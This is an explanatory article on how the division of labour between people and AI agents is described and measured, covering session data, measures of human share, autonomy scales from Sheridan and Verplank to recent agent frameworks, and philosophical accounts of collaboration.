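# Supervising AI agents or collaborating with them: how the division of labour between people and AI is described and measured

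## What is the difference between supervising an AI agent and collaborating with one?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, editing files or sending messages. A person gives it a goal, lets it work for a while without further instruction, and then looks at what it has done. Some people call the person's role supervision, like that of a manager with staff or a pilot monitoring an autopilot. Others call it collaboration, like that of two colleagues working together. The two words describe different arrangements, but people often use both for the same task, and it is not obvious how to measure the person's share of the work in either.

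Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an agent. The one given here follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models. It is practical because researchers can check logs to see whether a system has tools and which ones it used. The same study cites a shorter definition by the programmer Simon Willison, in which an agent uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. The loop is important because, after each action, the system takes in the result and selects the next action without anyone telling it to continue.

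### How a session runs

In an ordinary chat, the person takes part at every step. She asks why a spreadsheet formula fails, reads the answer, pastes in the correction, sees a new error and asks again. An agent with access to the file can change the formula, recalculate, find the new error and fix that too before she checks on it. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) describe this as a contrast between answering and acting. In their account, chat systems mostly supplied information and left the work to the user, while agents do the work on the user's behalf.

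Handing work over in this way is delegation, which means giving an agent a goal and letting it choose and carry out the steps. An instruction such as "fix this code" leaves most of the method open, so, as Mittal and colleagues point out, the user also gives the agent a good deal of discretion over how to do the job. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), three Google DeepMind researchers, argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation requires assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting a job into pieces. This raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

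A session is one continuous piece of work with an agent, and it consists of turns. A turn starts when the person sends a message and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the person interrupts it. The person then reviews the work and either writes the next message or ends the session.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each human message led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred, and the agent produced about 2,400 words of output per turn. A typical session therefore involved about four human messages and roughly forty agent actions. In early 2026, Anthropic put the median turn at about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

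Supervision can mean approving each action or letting the agent run and stepping in only when something looks wrong. How closely the person follows the work depends partly on settings. Claude Code requires the user to approve each action by default, but the user can turn this off.

### Three questions that separate the roles

Asking who sets the goal, who chooses the steps, and who checks the result is enough to tell the basic roles apart, although researchers have also built formal scales of autonomy with many levels.

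| Role | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the steps | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tool use | The person | The person | The person |
| Supervision | The person | The agent | The person |
| Collaboration | The person at first, then both as the work changes it | Both, each adjusting to the other | Both |

Supervision is a role in which a person sets goals for an agent, checks its work and steps in when needed, while the agent carries out the task. It differs from tool use only in that the agent chooses the steps. Someone who accepts or rejects a suggested sentence still chooses every step, however good the suggestions are. Supervision also requires checking the work, so a person who hands over a task and never looks at the result has delegated without supervising.

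Collaboration is harder to define. The working definition here is joint work in which both sides contribute to a shared goal and adjust to each other, though how much of each is required is in dispute. One way to tell collaboration from delegation is that both sides make proposals and corrections, and the goal itself may change. Delegation, as Tomašev and colleagues observe, is usually a one-way request. Real sessions are often near the border between supervision and collaboration. In Anthropic's sample, when Claude Code stopped a turn on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. A user who simply picks one is still supervising, but if the options lead her to rethink what she wanted, the exchange has begun to look like collaboration.

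The same person can pass through all these roles in an hour. Suppose a developer has to add a delete button to a company's dashboard. She has not decided whether a deleted record should vanish or move to an archive, so she discusses it with the agent, which finds that old invoices refer to those records. She had wanted the records gone, but now she settles on an archive with a time limit, and the agent redrafts the plan. Up to this point, they are collaborating. She moves to supervising when she hands over the plan, answers her email while the agent works, then runs the tests, tries the button and tells the agent to correct a faulty warning message. Finally, she uses the AI as a tool when she retypes a badly worded label and the editor's autocomplete fills in the end of the line.

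The developer in this example is invented, but real developers work in similar ways. *The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) observed 19 experienced developers, each working with coding agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes. One described revising plans with the AI "until I'm satisfied". Another said he did other work or watched YouTube while the agent ran, and a backend developer made a small correction by hand because "it was faster for me". The paper treats the whole cycle as supervision, including the joint planning and the hand repairs, which is reasonable if the word describes the job overall. But two people can agree on exactly what happened during the work and still disagree about what to call it. The three questions are easier to answer clearly for a stretch of work than for a whole project.

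### Five ways to state the human share

The roles describe who does what. They leave open how much of the work is the person's, and people who try to put a number on that use at least five different measures:

- Output share is the fraction of the finished product, such as words or lines of code, that AI produced. The human output share is the remainder.
- Decision share is the fraction of the meaningful choices in a piece of work that the person, or the AI, made.
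- Time share is the fraction of total working hours, human and agent, that people put in.
- Task share is the fraction of the tasks in a job or an economy that people do, that AI does, or that both do together.
- Marginal contribution is how much better or worse the result is with the person involved than with the AI alone.

Measures of the division of labour can differ widely, as an invented example shows. An analyst and an agent produce a 10,000-word report, and the agent writes 9,500 of the words. The analyst makes 9 of the 20 meaningful decisions, such as which competitors to include and which sales figures to trust. She works for 1.5 hours and the agent for 4.5. A panel scores the report's quality at 90 out of 100, compared with 60 for a report the analyst writes alone and 80 for one the agent writes alone.

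| Measure | Calculation | The analyst's part |
|---|---|---|
| Output share | 500 ÷ 10,000 words | 5% |
| Decision share | 9 ÷ 20 decisions | 45% |
| Time share | 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 4.5) hours | 25% |
| Marginal contribution | 90 − 80 points | 10 points |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. Output share counts every word equally, so a paragraph of boilerplate counts as much as a recommendation of the same length. Decision share counts choices instead, but someone must first decide which choices are meaningful, and a different list would give a different percentage. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and only 20% of the execution decisions, so their overall share depends heavily on how many of each are counted.

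The human time share depends partly on how fast the agent works. If a new model does the agent's part twice as fast, in 2.25 hours, the analyst's time share rises from 25% to 40%, although she has done nothing differently and the report is the same. Figures for whole organisations have the same problem. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agent hours outnumbered employees' hours six to one by August 2026, which makes the human share of the combined hours about 14%. That figure does not measure how much of the value people contributed.

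Marginal contribution comes closest to what an employer wants to know, but it doesn't divide the result into shares. The analyst adds 10 points to the 80 the agent would score alone, and the agent adds 30 to the 60 she would score alone, so their contributions don't sum to the report's 90. A contribution can also be negative. If the agent had scored 92 alone, the analyst's involvement would have lowered the report's score by 2 points, even though her words, decisions and hours were the same. The agent's solo score is hard to get in practice because someone has to let the agent do the whole job unaided and then score the result, which few workplaces have a reason to do.

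The table omits task share because that measure applies to whole jobs, and the report is only one task. To work out the analyst's task share, one would list everything her job involves (client calls, budgets, checking data, reports) and count the items that AI does or helps with. The count depends on whether it includes every task AI could be used for or only those it is used for. By one theoretical measure of possible use, which Anthropic compares with its own usage data, language models could take on 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office and administrative ones.

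The measures also do not show whether the analyst supervised the agent or collaborated with it. She might have briefed it once, left it to work and then marked up the draft, or she might have argued with it over the outline all morning. Either could produce 5%, 45% and 25%, because the measures count amounts, while supervision and collaboration differ in the pattern of the exchange.

### Why the choice of word matters

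The most visible consequence is who gets credit. If the analyst says she used an AI tool, her client will think of the report as hers. If she says she supervised an agent, she claims roughly the credit an editor or a team leader would. If she says she collaborated with one, she suggests something like joint authorship. She wrote 5% of the words and made 45% of the decisions, so she could defend any of these descriptions to one reader and seem to mislead another.

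For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about how they fitted language models into their work. Participants knew who was responsible for mistakes when they regarded the model as a tool, but became uneasy when they regarded it as a teammate. One participant, a researcher, said that "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". Participants still found it useful to think of the model as a teammate when brainstorming, as long as a person kept the final judgment.

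Experimental evidence suggests that calling AI an employee can change managers' behaviour as well as their attitudes. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly a third of managers in a Boston Consulting Group survey across the US, Canada and the European Union said their organisations framed AI as a teammate or employee. In the accompanying experiment, described in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, about 1,200 managers had 20 minutes to review five documents that contained errors. All the managers received the same documents, but some were told that an AI tool had produced them, some that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human had. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on the organisation chart, the ALEX-3 group monitored the work 16% less intensively than the tool group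 and shifted accountability from themselves towards the AI. The label had little effect on other managers, so it may do no harm until an organisation makes the role official.

Employers also design jobs around these words. A supervisor needs to specify work and judge it, which may call for different people from those who used to do it. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly stress autonomy and judgment relative to technical expertise. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes a team there that used to write short texts for the company's website. The team began using AI for the texts in spring 2026, and its members moved on to writing prompts and tests for the AI. Anthropic is an extreme case and sells the AI, but its *Working with AI* (2026), drawing on interviews at 58 client companies, also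 reports that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles.

The choice of word matters most when it implies a promise about safety. In law and safety policy, oversight means the power to understand, check, correct and stop an AI system. Supervision implies this power, to the extent the arrangements allow it, but collaboration does not, since a person can work closely with an agent on a document without seeing what else it is doing. The phrase "human in the loop" is even less precise. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* found technology companies using it in 2025 for an AI that assists a person throughout, for one that hands over control at sensitive moments such as payment, and for a person who reviews the finished work. Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but not approving every action. Reviewing a draft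 report at the end may meet that standard, but if the agent can also email the client, the review has to happen before the email is sent.

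## Which scales describe how work is divided, and what do they leave out?

Asking who sets the goal, who chooses the steps and who checks the result identifies a person's role, but not how closely they are involved. A developer who approves every command and one who checks in once an hour are both supervising. Researchers have tried to describe such differences since the 1950s, first with lists of what people and machines each do well and later with numbered levels of automation. Several scales for AI agents build on that work. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, traces the five-level scale it adopts back through the levels of driving automation to a 1978 report on undersea vehicles.

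### From Fitts's list to ten levels of automation

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors published a report on air navigation that included two short lists of what people and machines each did better. They thought people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, storing information for long periods and recalling the right parts, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly to control signals, applying great force smoothly, storing information briefly and then erasing it, and reasoning deductively. A designer could use the lists to assign each function in a job to whichever did it better.

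Dividing work according to lists of what people and machines each do better sounds good in theory but is difficult in practice, according to the textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025). One difficulty is that the lists go out of date. *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) found that people more recently considered machines better at detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts had assigned to humans. It adds that the 1951 report had foreseen some of this. The lists also assign each function wholly to one side, so they can't describe a plan that an agent drafts and a person rewrites.

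The idea of levels comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people operate the arms and sensors of undersea vehicles from a distance. People then tended to think of a system as either automated or not, according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, and the two engineers proposed a range in between. In the short version that researchers usually cite, the levels are:

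1. The computer offers no help, and the person makes every decision and takes every action.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto an action before carrying it out.
7. The computer acts and then always informs the person.
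8. The computer acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and acts on its own, ignoring the person.

The biggest step is from level 5, where the system acts only if the person approves, to level 6, where it acts unless she objects in time. At level 6, a distracted person therefore consents by default. The levels above 6 differ only in what the person learns afterwards.

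In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the single scale into four, one each for gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting, because a system can be highly automated in one function and hardly at all in another. In examples from Hornbæk and colleagues, a radar that locks onto a target automates some of the gathering, software that predicts a factory's output from past data automates analysis, and a route planner that steers around bad weather automates a decision. Deciding differs from analysing because it requires assumptions about how good or bad different outcomes are, such as how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a storm. On the decision scale, a cockpit system that recommends a manoeuvre to avoid hitting the ground is at level 4, because the pilot can ignore the recommendation. A system that takes control when the pilot fails to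 respond is at level 5 to 8, depending on how much time and information the pilot gets.

The car industry kept a single scale, on which the US Society of Automotive Engineers defines six levels, from 0, where the driver controls everything, to 5, where the car can drive itself in every situation a human driver could handle. These levels have shaped regulation as well as engineering, which is one reason people wanted a similar scale for AI agents.

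### Scales made for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is the best-known attempt to grade agents by what is left for the user to do. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user, and it names each level after the user's role. To show that the level doesn't depend on the technology, the paper describes a hypothetical agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level. The user also makes the same request each time, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

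| Level | The user's role | What happens with the request | Example system, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. She analyses the data while the agent reads reports, and she can take over its part. | OpenAI's Operator |
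| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further. She can pause it and request changes. | GitHub Copilot Agent |
| L4 | Approver | The agent shows its plan without asking for comments. It stops when it needs a password, or to confirm the report's format. | Devin |
| L5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its activity log or switch it off. | The AI Scientist |

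The levels differ mainly in which controls the user has. At L2 she can edit the agent's work and take over at any point. At L3 she may have to send a message and let the agent make the change, and by L5 she has only an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of L5 usually outweigh the benefits, except in closed test environments and for work so complex that a person's intervention would make it worse.

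Level names can mislead anyone who compares scales, because the same name can describe different divisions of work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of published criteria and metrics, includes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the consultant and does substantial work only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent runs the project. Morris and colleagues also require "co-equal" work for their collaborator level, whereas Feng and colleagues require only that both sides can plan and carry out tasks and hand them over. Another scale in the compendium runs from systems that perform a single automated task to systems that perform a range of them, so it measures breadth and leaves out the person's role.

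Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, begin with the task instead of the agent. Their Human Agency Scale rates how much human involvement a task needs:

- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best.
- H3: the agent and the person form an equal partnership and do better than either alone.
- H4: the agent requires human input to complete the task.
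- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

The H scale runs in the opposite direction from Feng and colleagues' L scale. L1 is the agent that does least by itself, while H1 is a task that needs no person. Shao and colleagues consider H1 and H2 tasks suitable for automation, where the AI takes over the task, and H3 to H5 tasks suitable for augmentation, where the AI helps a person who remains involved.

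#### What workers and experts said about the same tasks

Between January and May 2025, the same team asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each job involves. The researchers chose tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least monthly, such as a credit analyst's assessment of the risk of a loan. They recruited participants through two freelance and survey platforms and LinkedIn. Each worker gave a short spoken interview and then rated only tasks they knew from their job. For each task, at least two of 52 AI experts who research or build agents rated the level of human involvement that current technology made feasible.

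Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9% of the tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5%, and less for about a quarter. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The widest gaps tended to be in jobs that experts considered easiest to hand over. Experts rated 16 occupations mostly H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents, and these 16 included five of the ten occupations with the largest disagreement. Editors were the only group of workers who mostly chose H5, while experts gave that rating to mathematicians and aerospace engineers. The experts were judging the systems of early 2025, and their rating for mathematicians quickly became outdated. Researchers in mathematics now use autonomy levels to describe AI's part in a result.

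Shao and colleagues treat workers' ratings as the level of involvement workers want, but the survey question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who answers "considerable" may want to stay involved, or may doubt that the AI can manage alone. A separate question, about how much workers would want an AI to do the task for them if it could do it completely, came closer to measuring desire. On average, workers were favourable for 46.1% of the tasks, though for only 17.1% in arts, design and media. The 47.5% is therefore better evidence that workers and AI researchers disagree about what the same task requires, and can't be taken as a measure of general resistance to automation.

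The middle answer in the survey, H3, was worded as "moderate collaboration". This is a weaker statement than an equal partnership that outperforms either side, so many people who chose H3 may not have had a partnership in mind. The experts disagreed among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 for the scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The definition of H4 has also changed since 2025. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to about 250,000 chats and described H4 as the person leading with the AI's assistance. This definition is about who led the conversation, whereas the 2025 version is about what the task requires. The two can give different ratings, because a person can lead on a task that the AI could have done alone.

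#### Microsoft's four patterns

Microsoft published its own account of software work in 2026. It is a company's description, without data on how common each pattern is, and Microsoft owns GitHub, two of whose products serve as examples. It describes four patterns that have appeared over roughly four years:

- Author: the developer writes the code, and a tool such as GitHub Copilot suggests the next line. The unit of work is a line or a function.
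- Editor: the developer describes a feature, a tool such as Cursor Composer drafts all of it, and the developer decides what to keep.
- Director: the developer writes a specification and hands over a whole task. The agent plans, writes and tests the code, and the developer evaluates the finished product. Microsoft's example is Claude Code.
- Orchestrator: the developer runs several agents at once on a shared backlog of tasks, sets the rules and deals with the exceptions they raise.

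Microsoft's scale includes the smallest piece of work a person has to sign off on, which the other scales mostly leave out. A director who approves one finished feature and an orchestrator who oversees fifty might have the same controls over each agent, but the orchestrator has far less time for each one.

### One coding agent on five scales

To test the scales, suppose the developer who added a delete button to her company's dashboard is using Claude Code. She has agreed with it that deleted records will go to an archive, and she has turned off the setting that makes her approve each action. The agent then works out its approach, explores the existing code, runs commands and edits files, as Park and colleagues describe coding agents doing in general. Only the last placement below comes from the scale itself, while the others apply the scales' definitions to her session.

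| Scale | Placement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels | 7 | The agent acts and then reports what it did. |
| The four functions | 7 for gathering, analysing and acting; split for deciding | She decided to archive the records. The agent decided how to write the code. |
| Feng and colleagues' user roles | Between L2 and L3 | The agent does most of the work, as at L3, but she can edit the files or take over, as at L2. |
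| Human Agency Scale | H1 or H4 | Experts rated programmers' tasks mostly H1, but this one needed her decision about old records. |
| Microsoft's patterns | Director, third of four | She hands over a specified task and evaluates the finished product. |

A placement on one of these scales can't be converted into a placement on another. The agent is past the middle of the ten levels and somewhat below the middle of the five user roles, while the task is at or near either end of the Human Agency Scale. If a report calls her work "level 3", the reader would need to know which scale the writer used, and even then might not know whether she chose the archive.

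The scales differ more clearly when the approvals are turned back on. On the ten levels, the agent drops from 7 to 5, because nothing happens until she agrees. Its autonomy also falls under Feng and colleagues' definition, since they write that a capable agent can still have low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. They list approval before actions among the controls for L1, but at L1 the user does the planning, which she has left to the agent, and their "approver" level is L4, where she would approve only the consequential actions. The rating on the Human Agency Scale stays the same because the task is the same. She also remains a director in Microsoft's sense if she judges the work by the finished button, although she now sees every step.

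### Three objections to levels

The table's row for deciding shows why critics distrust a single number. The developer made the decision that mattered to the company's accounts, and the agent made dozens of others that she may never notice. Rating four functions separately helps to show that acting and deciding can be divided differently between person and agent, but it doesn't separate large decisions from small ones. An agent gathers, analyses, decides and acts many times within a turn, so any single rating for "deciding" averages choices of very different importance. The four ratings also leave out setting the goal and checking the result.

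Models built on human information processing also may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The human-factors researcher David Kaber made this point, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept it in their reply to him. They were discussing automation in real operating environments, not AI agents, but a developer who spends forty minutes planning, waiting, reviewing and making repairs by hand is doing more than one stage of a four-stage model. Sheridan's later account of supervision as a cycle of stages describes her work more closely.

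Another complaint is that levels suggest higher is better. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the ten levels, even with four functions added, imply that full automation is the goal. He cites a report for the US Defense Science Board that called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development. Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds that the 1978 report never offered them as guidance for design. The newer scales come with explicit warnings. Feng and colleagues write that more autonomy doesn't simply mean a better agent, and Shao and colleagues write that higher levels of human agency are not inherently better.

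The warnings are fair, but people tend to read an ordered list as a ranking of merit, and those who write the lists sometimes do too. Microsoft calls its patterns "a diagnostic, not a progression", but in the same article it describes software engineering as having moved through them in sequence, says "the same progression" is now taking months in other fields, and expects some of today's editor work to become director work within a year. Its practical advice is more useful than either label. Work is ready to hand over when it has a clear specification, a measurable standard of quality, and feedback that the agent can use without a person at every step. By that test, a routine bug fix with good automated checks may be director work today, while a marketing campaign may remain editor work for years, however advanced the company is.

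The remaining objection is that people attach a level to a model when it belongs to the way someone has deployed it. Feng and colleagues illustrate this well with their single agent at five levels. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but regularly asks for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. Nobody can therefore say how autonomous a model is without specifying its tools, permissions and environment. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate when the tools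 or the environment changed.

The result of their proposed test for assigning the level would depend partly on the agent's capability, which the researchers wanted to keep separate. The tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without help and calls it L5 if it reaches the required score on all of them. Otherwise a person first gives approvals, then feedback, then more direct help, until the agent passes. A stronger model would usually pass with less help. The exception is an agent whose developers have made it stop and wait for a user, since it would fail the first round however capable it was.

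A certificate would also describe only the agent's design. If the user clicks "approve" without reading, an L4 agent can act almost as freely as an L5 agent, but it is still rated L4. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem and note that an agent that needs only one simple approval to earn money by itself is about as risky as one that needs none.

### High automation with high human control

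Most of these scales assume that whatever the machine gains in automation, the person loses in control. Shneiderman rejects that assumption. He puts automation on one axis and human control on the other, which gives four combinations:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Cameras, lifts, surgical robots |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

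A modern camera sets the focus and exposure, but the photographer still chooses the picture and the moment. A surgical robot automates fine movement, which gives the surgeon more precise control than she would have with her hands alone. In both cases the automation increases what the person can direct. Shneiderman doesn't want every system to combine high automation with high human control. An airbag has to deploy before anyone could make a decision, and a pianist would gain nothing from having the playing automated.

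Both automation and human control can be excessive. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left an automated flight-control system out of the user manual and didn't train pilots to override it. Excessive human control can also kill people, so some trains limit how fast a driver can take a curve. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates the framework and treats excessive automation and excessive human control as separate failures, each with its own risks.

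Claude Code was hard to place among the user roles because they put automation and human control on a single scale. The agent did nearly all the execution, which placed it higher, but the developer could still interrupt it, edit its files and reject the result, which placed it lower. Shneiderman's chart gives automation and human control separate axes, so both can be high, and an employer could try to improve both. But the chart has no units, so it doesn't show how to weigh a veto over one important decision against approval of forty minor ones. A control may also be of little use to someone who lacks the time or knowledge to use it. Shneiderman wrote in 2020 that combining high control with high automation for complex, poorly understood tasks was still at the research frontier.

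Shneiderman would not call the combination collaboration, either. He writes that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and that designers who stop thinking of them that way will build better tools and keep responsibility clear. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, use "collaborator" for a user who shares the planning and the work with an agent, and Shao and colleagues call their middle level an equal partnership. Shneiderman could accept every fact about the developer's morning with her agent, including that it changed her mind about the records, and still call the agent a very good tool.

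## Is it still collaboration when AI produces most of the output?

Whether Shneiderman is right to reject the word "collaborator" depends on what collaboration requires. Philosophers have asked how acting together differs from acting side by side, and engineers have asked what a machine must do to join a team. The best-known answers from both fields leave out how much of the finished product each party makes.

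In his 1960 essay "Man-Computer Symbiosis", the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed an arrangement that he called a partnership, although the computer would have done most of the labour. He had kept a record of his working time and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as finding information and plotting graphs. He wanted a computer to take over the routine work while the person set the goals, framed the hypotheses and evaluated the results. He also wanted the two to work through problems together, so that the person would not have to foresee every step and program it in advance. He expected this partnership to be a stage on the way to machines that could think alone, though he said it might last ten years or five hundred.

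### What it takes to act together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* introduces its topic with an example from John Searle. In one case, people scattered around a park all run to a shelter because it has started to rain. In the other, dancers make exactly the same movements as part of a performance. The dancers are doing something together and the people escaping the rain aren't. Searle concluded that the difference lies in what the participants intend. If he is right, even a complete log of what a person and an AI agent did might not show whether they did it together.

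The philosopher Michael Bratman developed an influential account of those intentions. His 1992 paper on what he called shared cooperative activity gives it three features, which Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, summarises:

- Mutual responsiveness: each party adjusts its actions and intentions to the other's.
- Commitment to the joint activity: each party intends that they do the thing together.
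- Commitment to mutual support: each party is prepared to help the other with its part, at least in some circumstances.

The participants' more detailed plans also have to fit together. If two people intend to paint a house, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple, they don't yet share an intention to paint it. But participants can have quite different reasons for taking part. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, legislators from rival parties pass a law together even though each finds the other's motives unacceptable.

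*A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) gives a fuller version, using the example of two people who travel to Boston together. Each intends that they go together and that the other's intention help bring this about, which rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of the car. Each also intends that their plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way. Other things being equal, each will keep to the plan only if the other does, and all of this is largely in the open between them.

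Bratman presents these conditions as sufficient for acting together but leaves open whether they are necessary, since other psychological mechanisms might serve the same function. A critic who argues that an agent isn't collaborating because it lacks human intentions must therefore also show that nothing else in the agent serves that function. But the theory gives only limited support to the claim that agents do collaborate, because Bratman designed it for equals. His 2008 draft, *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, covers only small groups without unequal authority, such as two people singing a duet, and excludes an orchestra with a conductor. A developer who can overrule her agent or switch it off is more like the conductor.

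### What makes automation a team player

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, approach the question as engineers, starting from four requirements for joint work among people. Participants must enter a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and repair misunderstandings. They must be able to predict one another's actions and to redirect one another as conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, the shared knowledge and assumptions they rely on when they communicate.

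Most of the ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. An agent should have a model of what the other participants are trying to do and whether they are in trouble. It should make its status, intentions and limits obvious, and interpret people's signals. It should be able to negotiate over goals, direct people's attention to what matters without flooding them with messages, and help limit the effort spent on coordination.

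Aviation shows what can happen when automation can't tell people that it is having difficulty. When ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate for the uneven lift without the crew noticing. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the autopilot nears its limit, and then have to take over late and unprepared. The usual remedy is to add an alarm, but an alarm with a fixed threshold tends to go off too early or too late. A good human co-pilot would mention that the plane was getting harder to hold level, which requires judging what the captain already knows. Klein and colleagues thought that getting machines to communicate that well would push the limits of technology.

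They didn't think any automation that existed or was foreseeable at the time could fully enter the Compact that people make with one another. They imagined that future agents might join a team as "a young child or a novice" can, taking language too literally and missing important parts of the situation. They also noticed that two of their aims conflicted, because an agent that adapts more to its user may become harder for the user to predict.

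### Does a person who only prompts contribute anything?

A common argument against the word "collaboration" runs as follows:

1. Collaboration needs contributions from both sides.
2. A person who only gives a prompt and accepts the result contributes little.
3. Therefore, most delegation to AI is not collaboration.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that most people who delegate only give a prompt and accept the result. Researchers try to settle this empirically in usage reports by sorting conversations into types. In Anthropic's coding data, the typical session had about four human messages, and people made most of the planning decisions. Those users did more than prompt and accept, though programmers may not be typical. The other two premises can be tested without usage data, because people took credit for work they hadn't carried out long before AI existed.

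A film director may appear in no shot, operate no camera and write none of the script, so her output share could be zero. She still contributes a great deal by asking for another take, choosing between takes, and changing a scene when an actor finds a better way to play it. Both sides have to contribute for a film to be a collaboration, but a contribution doesn't have to be part of what the audience sees.

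Two sides can both contribute to a piece of work without collaborating on it. An architect whose drawings settle where every wall goes has contributed heavily to a building, even though the builders lay every brick. But if she never visits the site, she hasn't worked jointly with them on its construction. She would be collaborating if the builders found soft ground and proposed different foundations, and she redrew the plan. A user who writes a ten-page specification for an agent and then accepts whatever it builds has likewise contributed without collaborating, so the length of a specification is not evidence of collaboration.

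The head of a laboratory is a harder case because the job varies so much. One head argues with her students about odd results every week. Another raises the money, suggests a question and reads the final draft, which is close to giving a prompt and accepting the result. But if nobody else had thought to ask that question, it may have mattered more than a year of experiments. The claim that someone who works this way contributes little is false when the prompt contains the idea, but much more plausible when the prompt is "find something publishable in this data".

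The claim best fits some clients of ghostwriters. A client who gives weeks of interviews and corrects each chapter supplies most of a memoir's content without writing any of it. Another client asks for a book on leadership, pays the fee and puts his name on the cover. Most people would say he bought the book, because he contributed only a topic and money. His name is on it because of a contract, so credit is a poor guide to who collaborated. Journals and courts have their own rules for assigning credit.

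Someone who writes nothing can therefore still contribute through goals, selection and judgment, provided that these change the result. Suppose an agent produces three drafts that readers would score at 60, 70 and 80. A person who picks one at random gets 70 on average. If she reliably recognises the best one, she gets 80, so her choice adds 10 points. If the agent could have ranked the drafts equally well, her choice adds nothing over letting the agent choose. Similarly, approving a draft involves judgment only if she would have rejected something worse.

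The argument would be stronger if it depended less on how much the person contributes and more on whether the parties respond to each other. The absent architect contributes far more than the client who bought a book, but neither is collaborating, because neither adjusts to anything the other side does. By that standard, delegation becomes collaboration when the agent's findings change what the person wants and her response changes what the agent does. This may happen in one short exchange during hours of unattended work.

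### Teammate or tool

Some researchers use "teammate" for the kind of machine they want to build. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues want machines to function "less like tools and more like teammates", and they base their design on interdependence between person and machine. Bradshaw also co-wrote the ten challenges, so engineers can use the word as a goal and still believe that machines fall well short of it.

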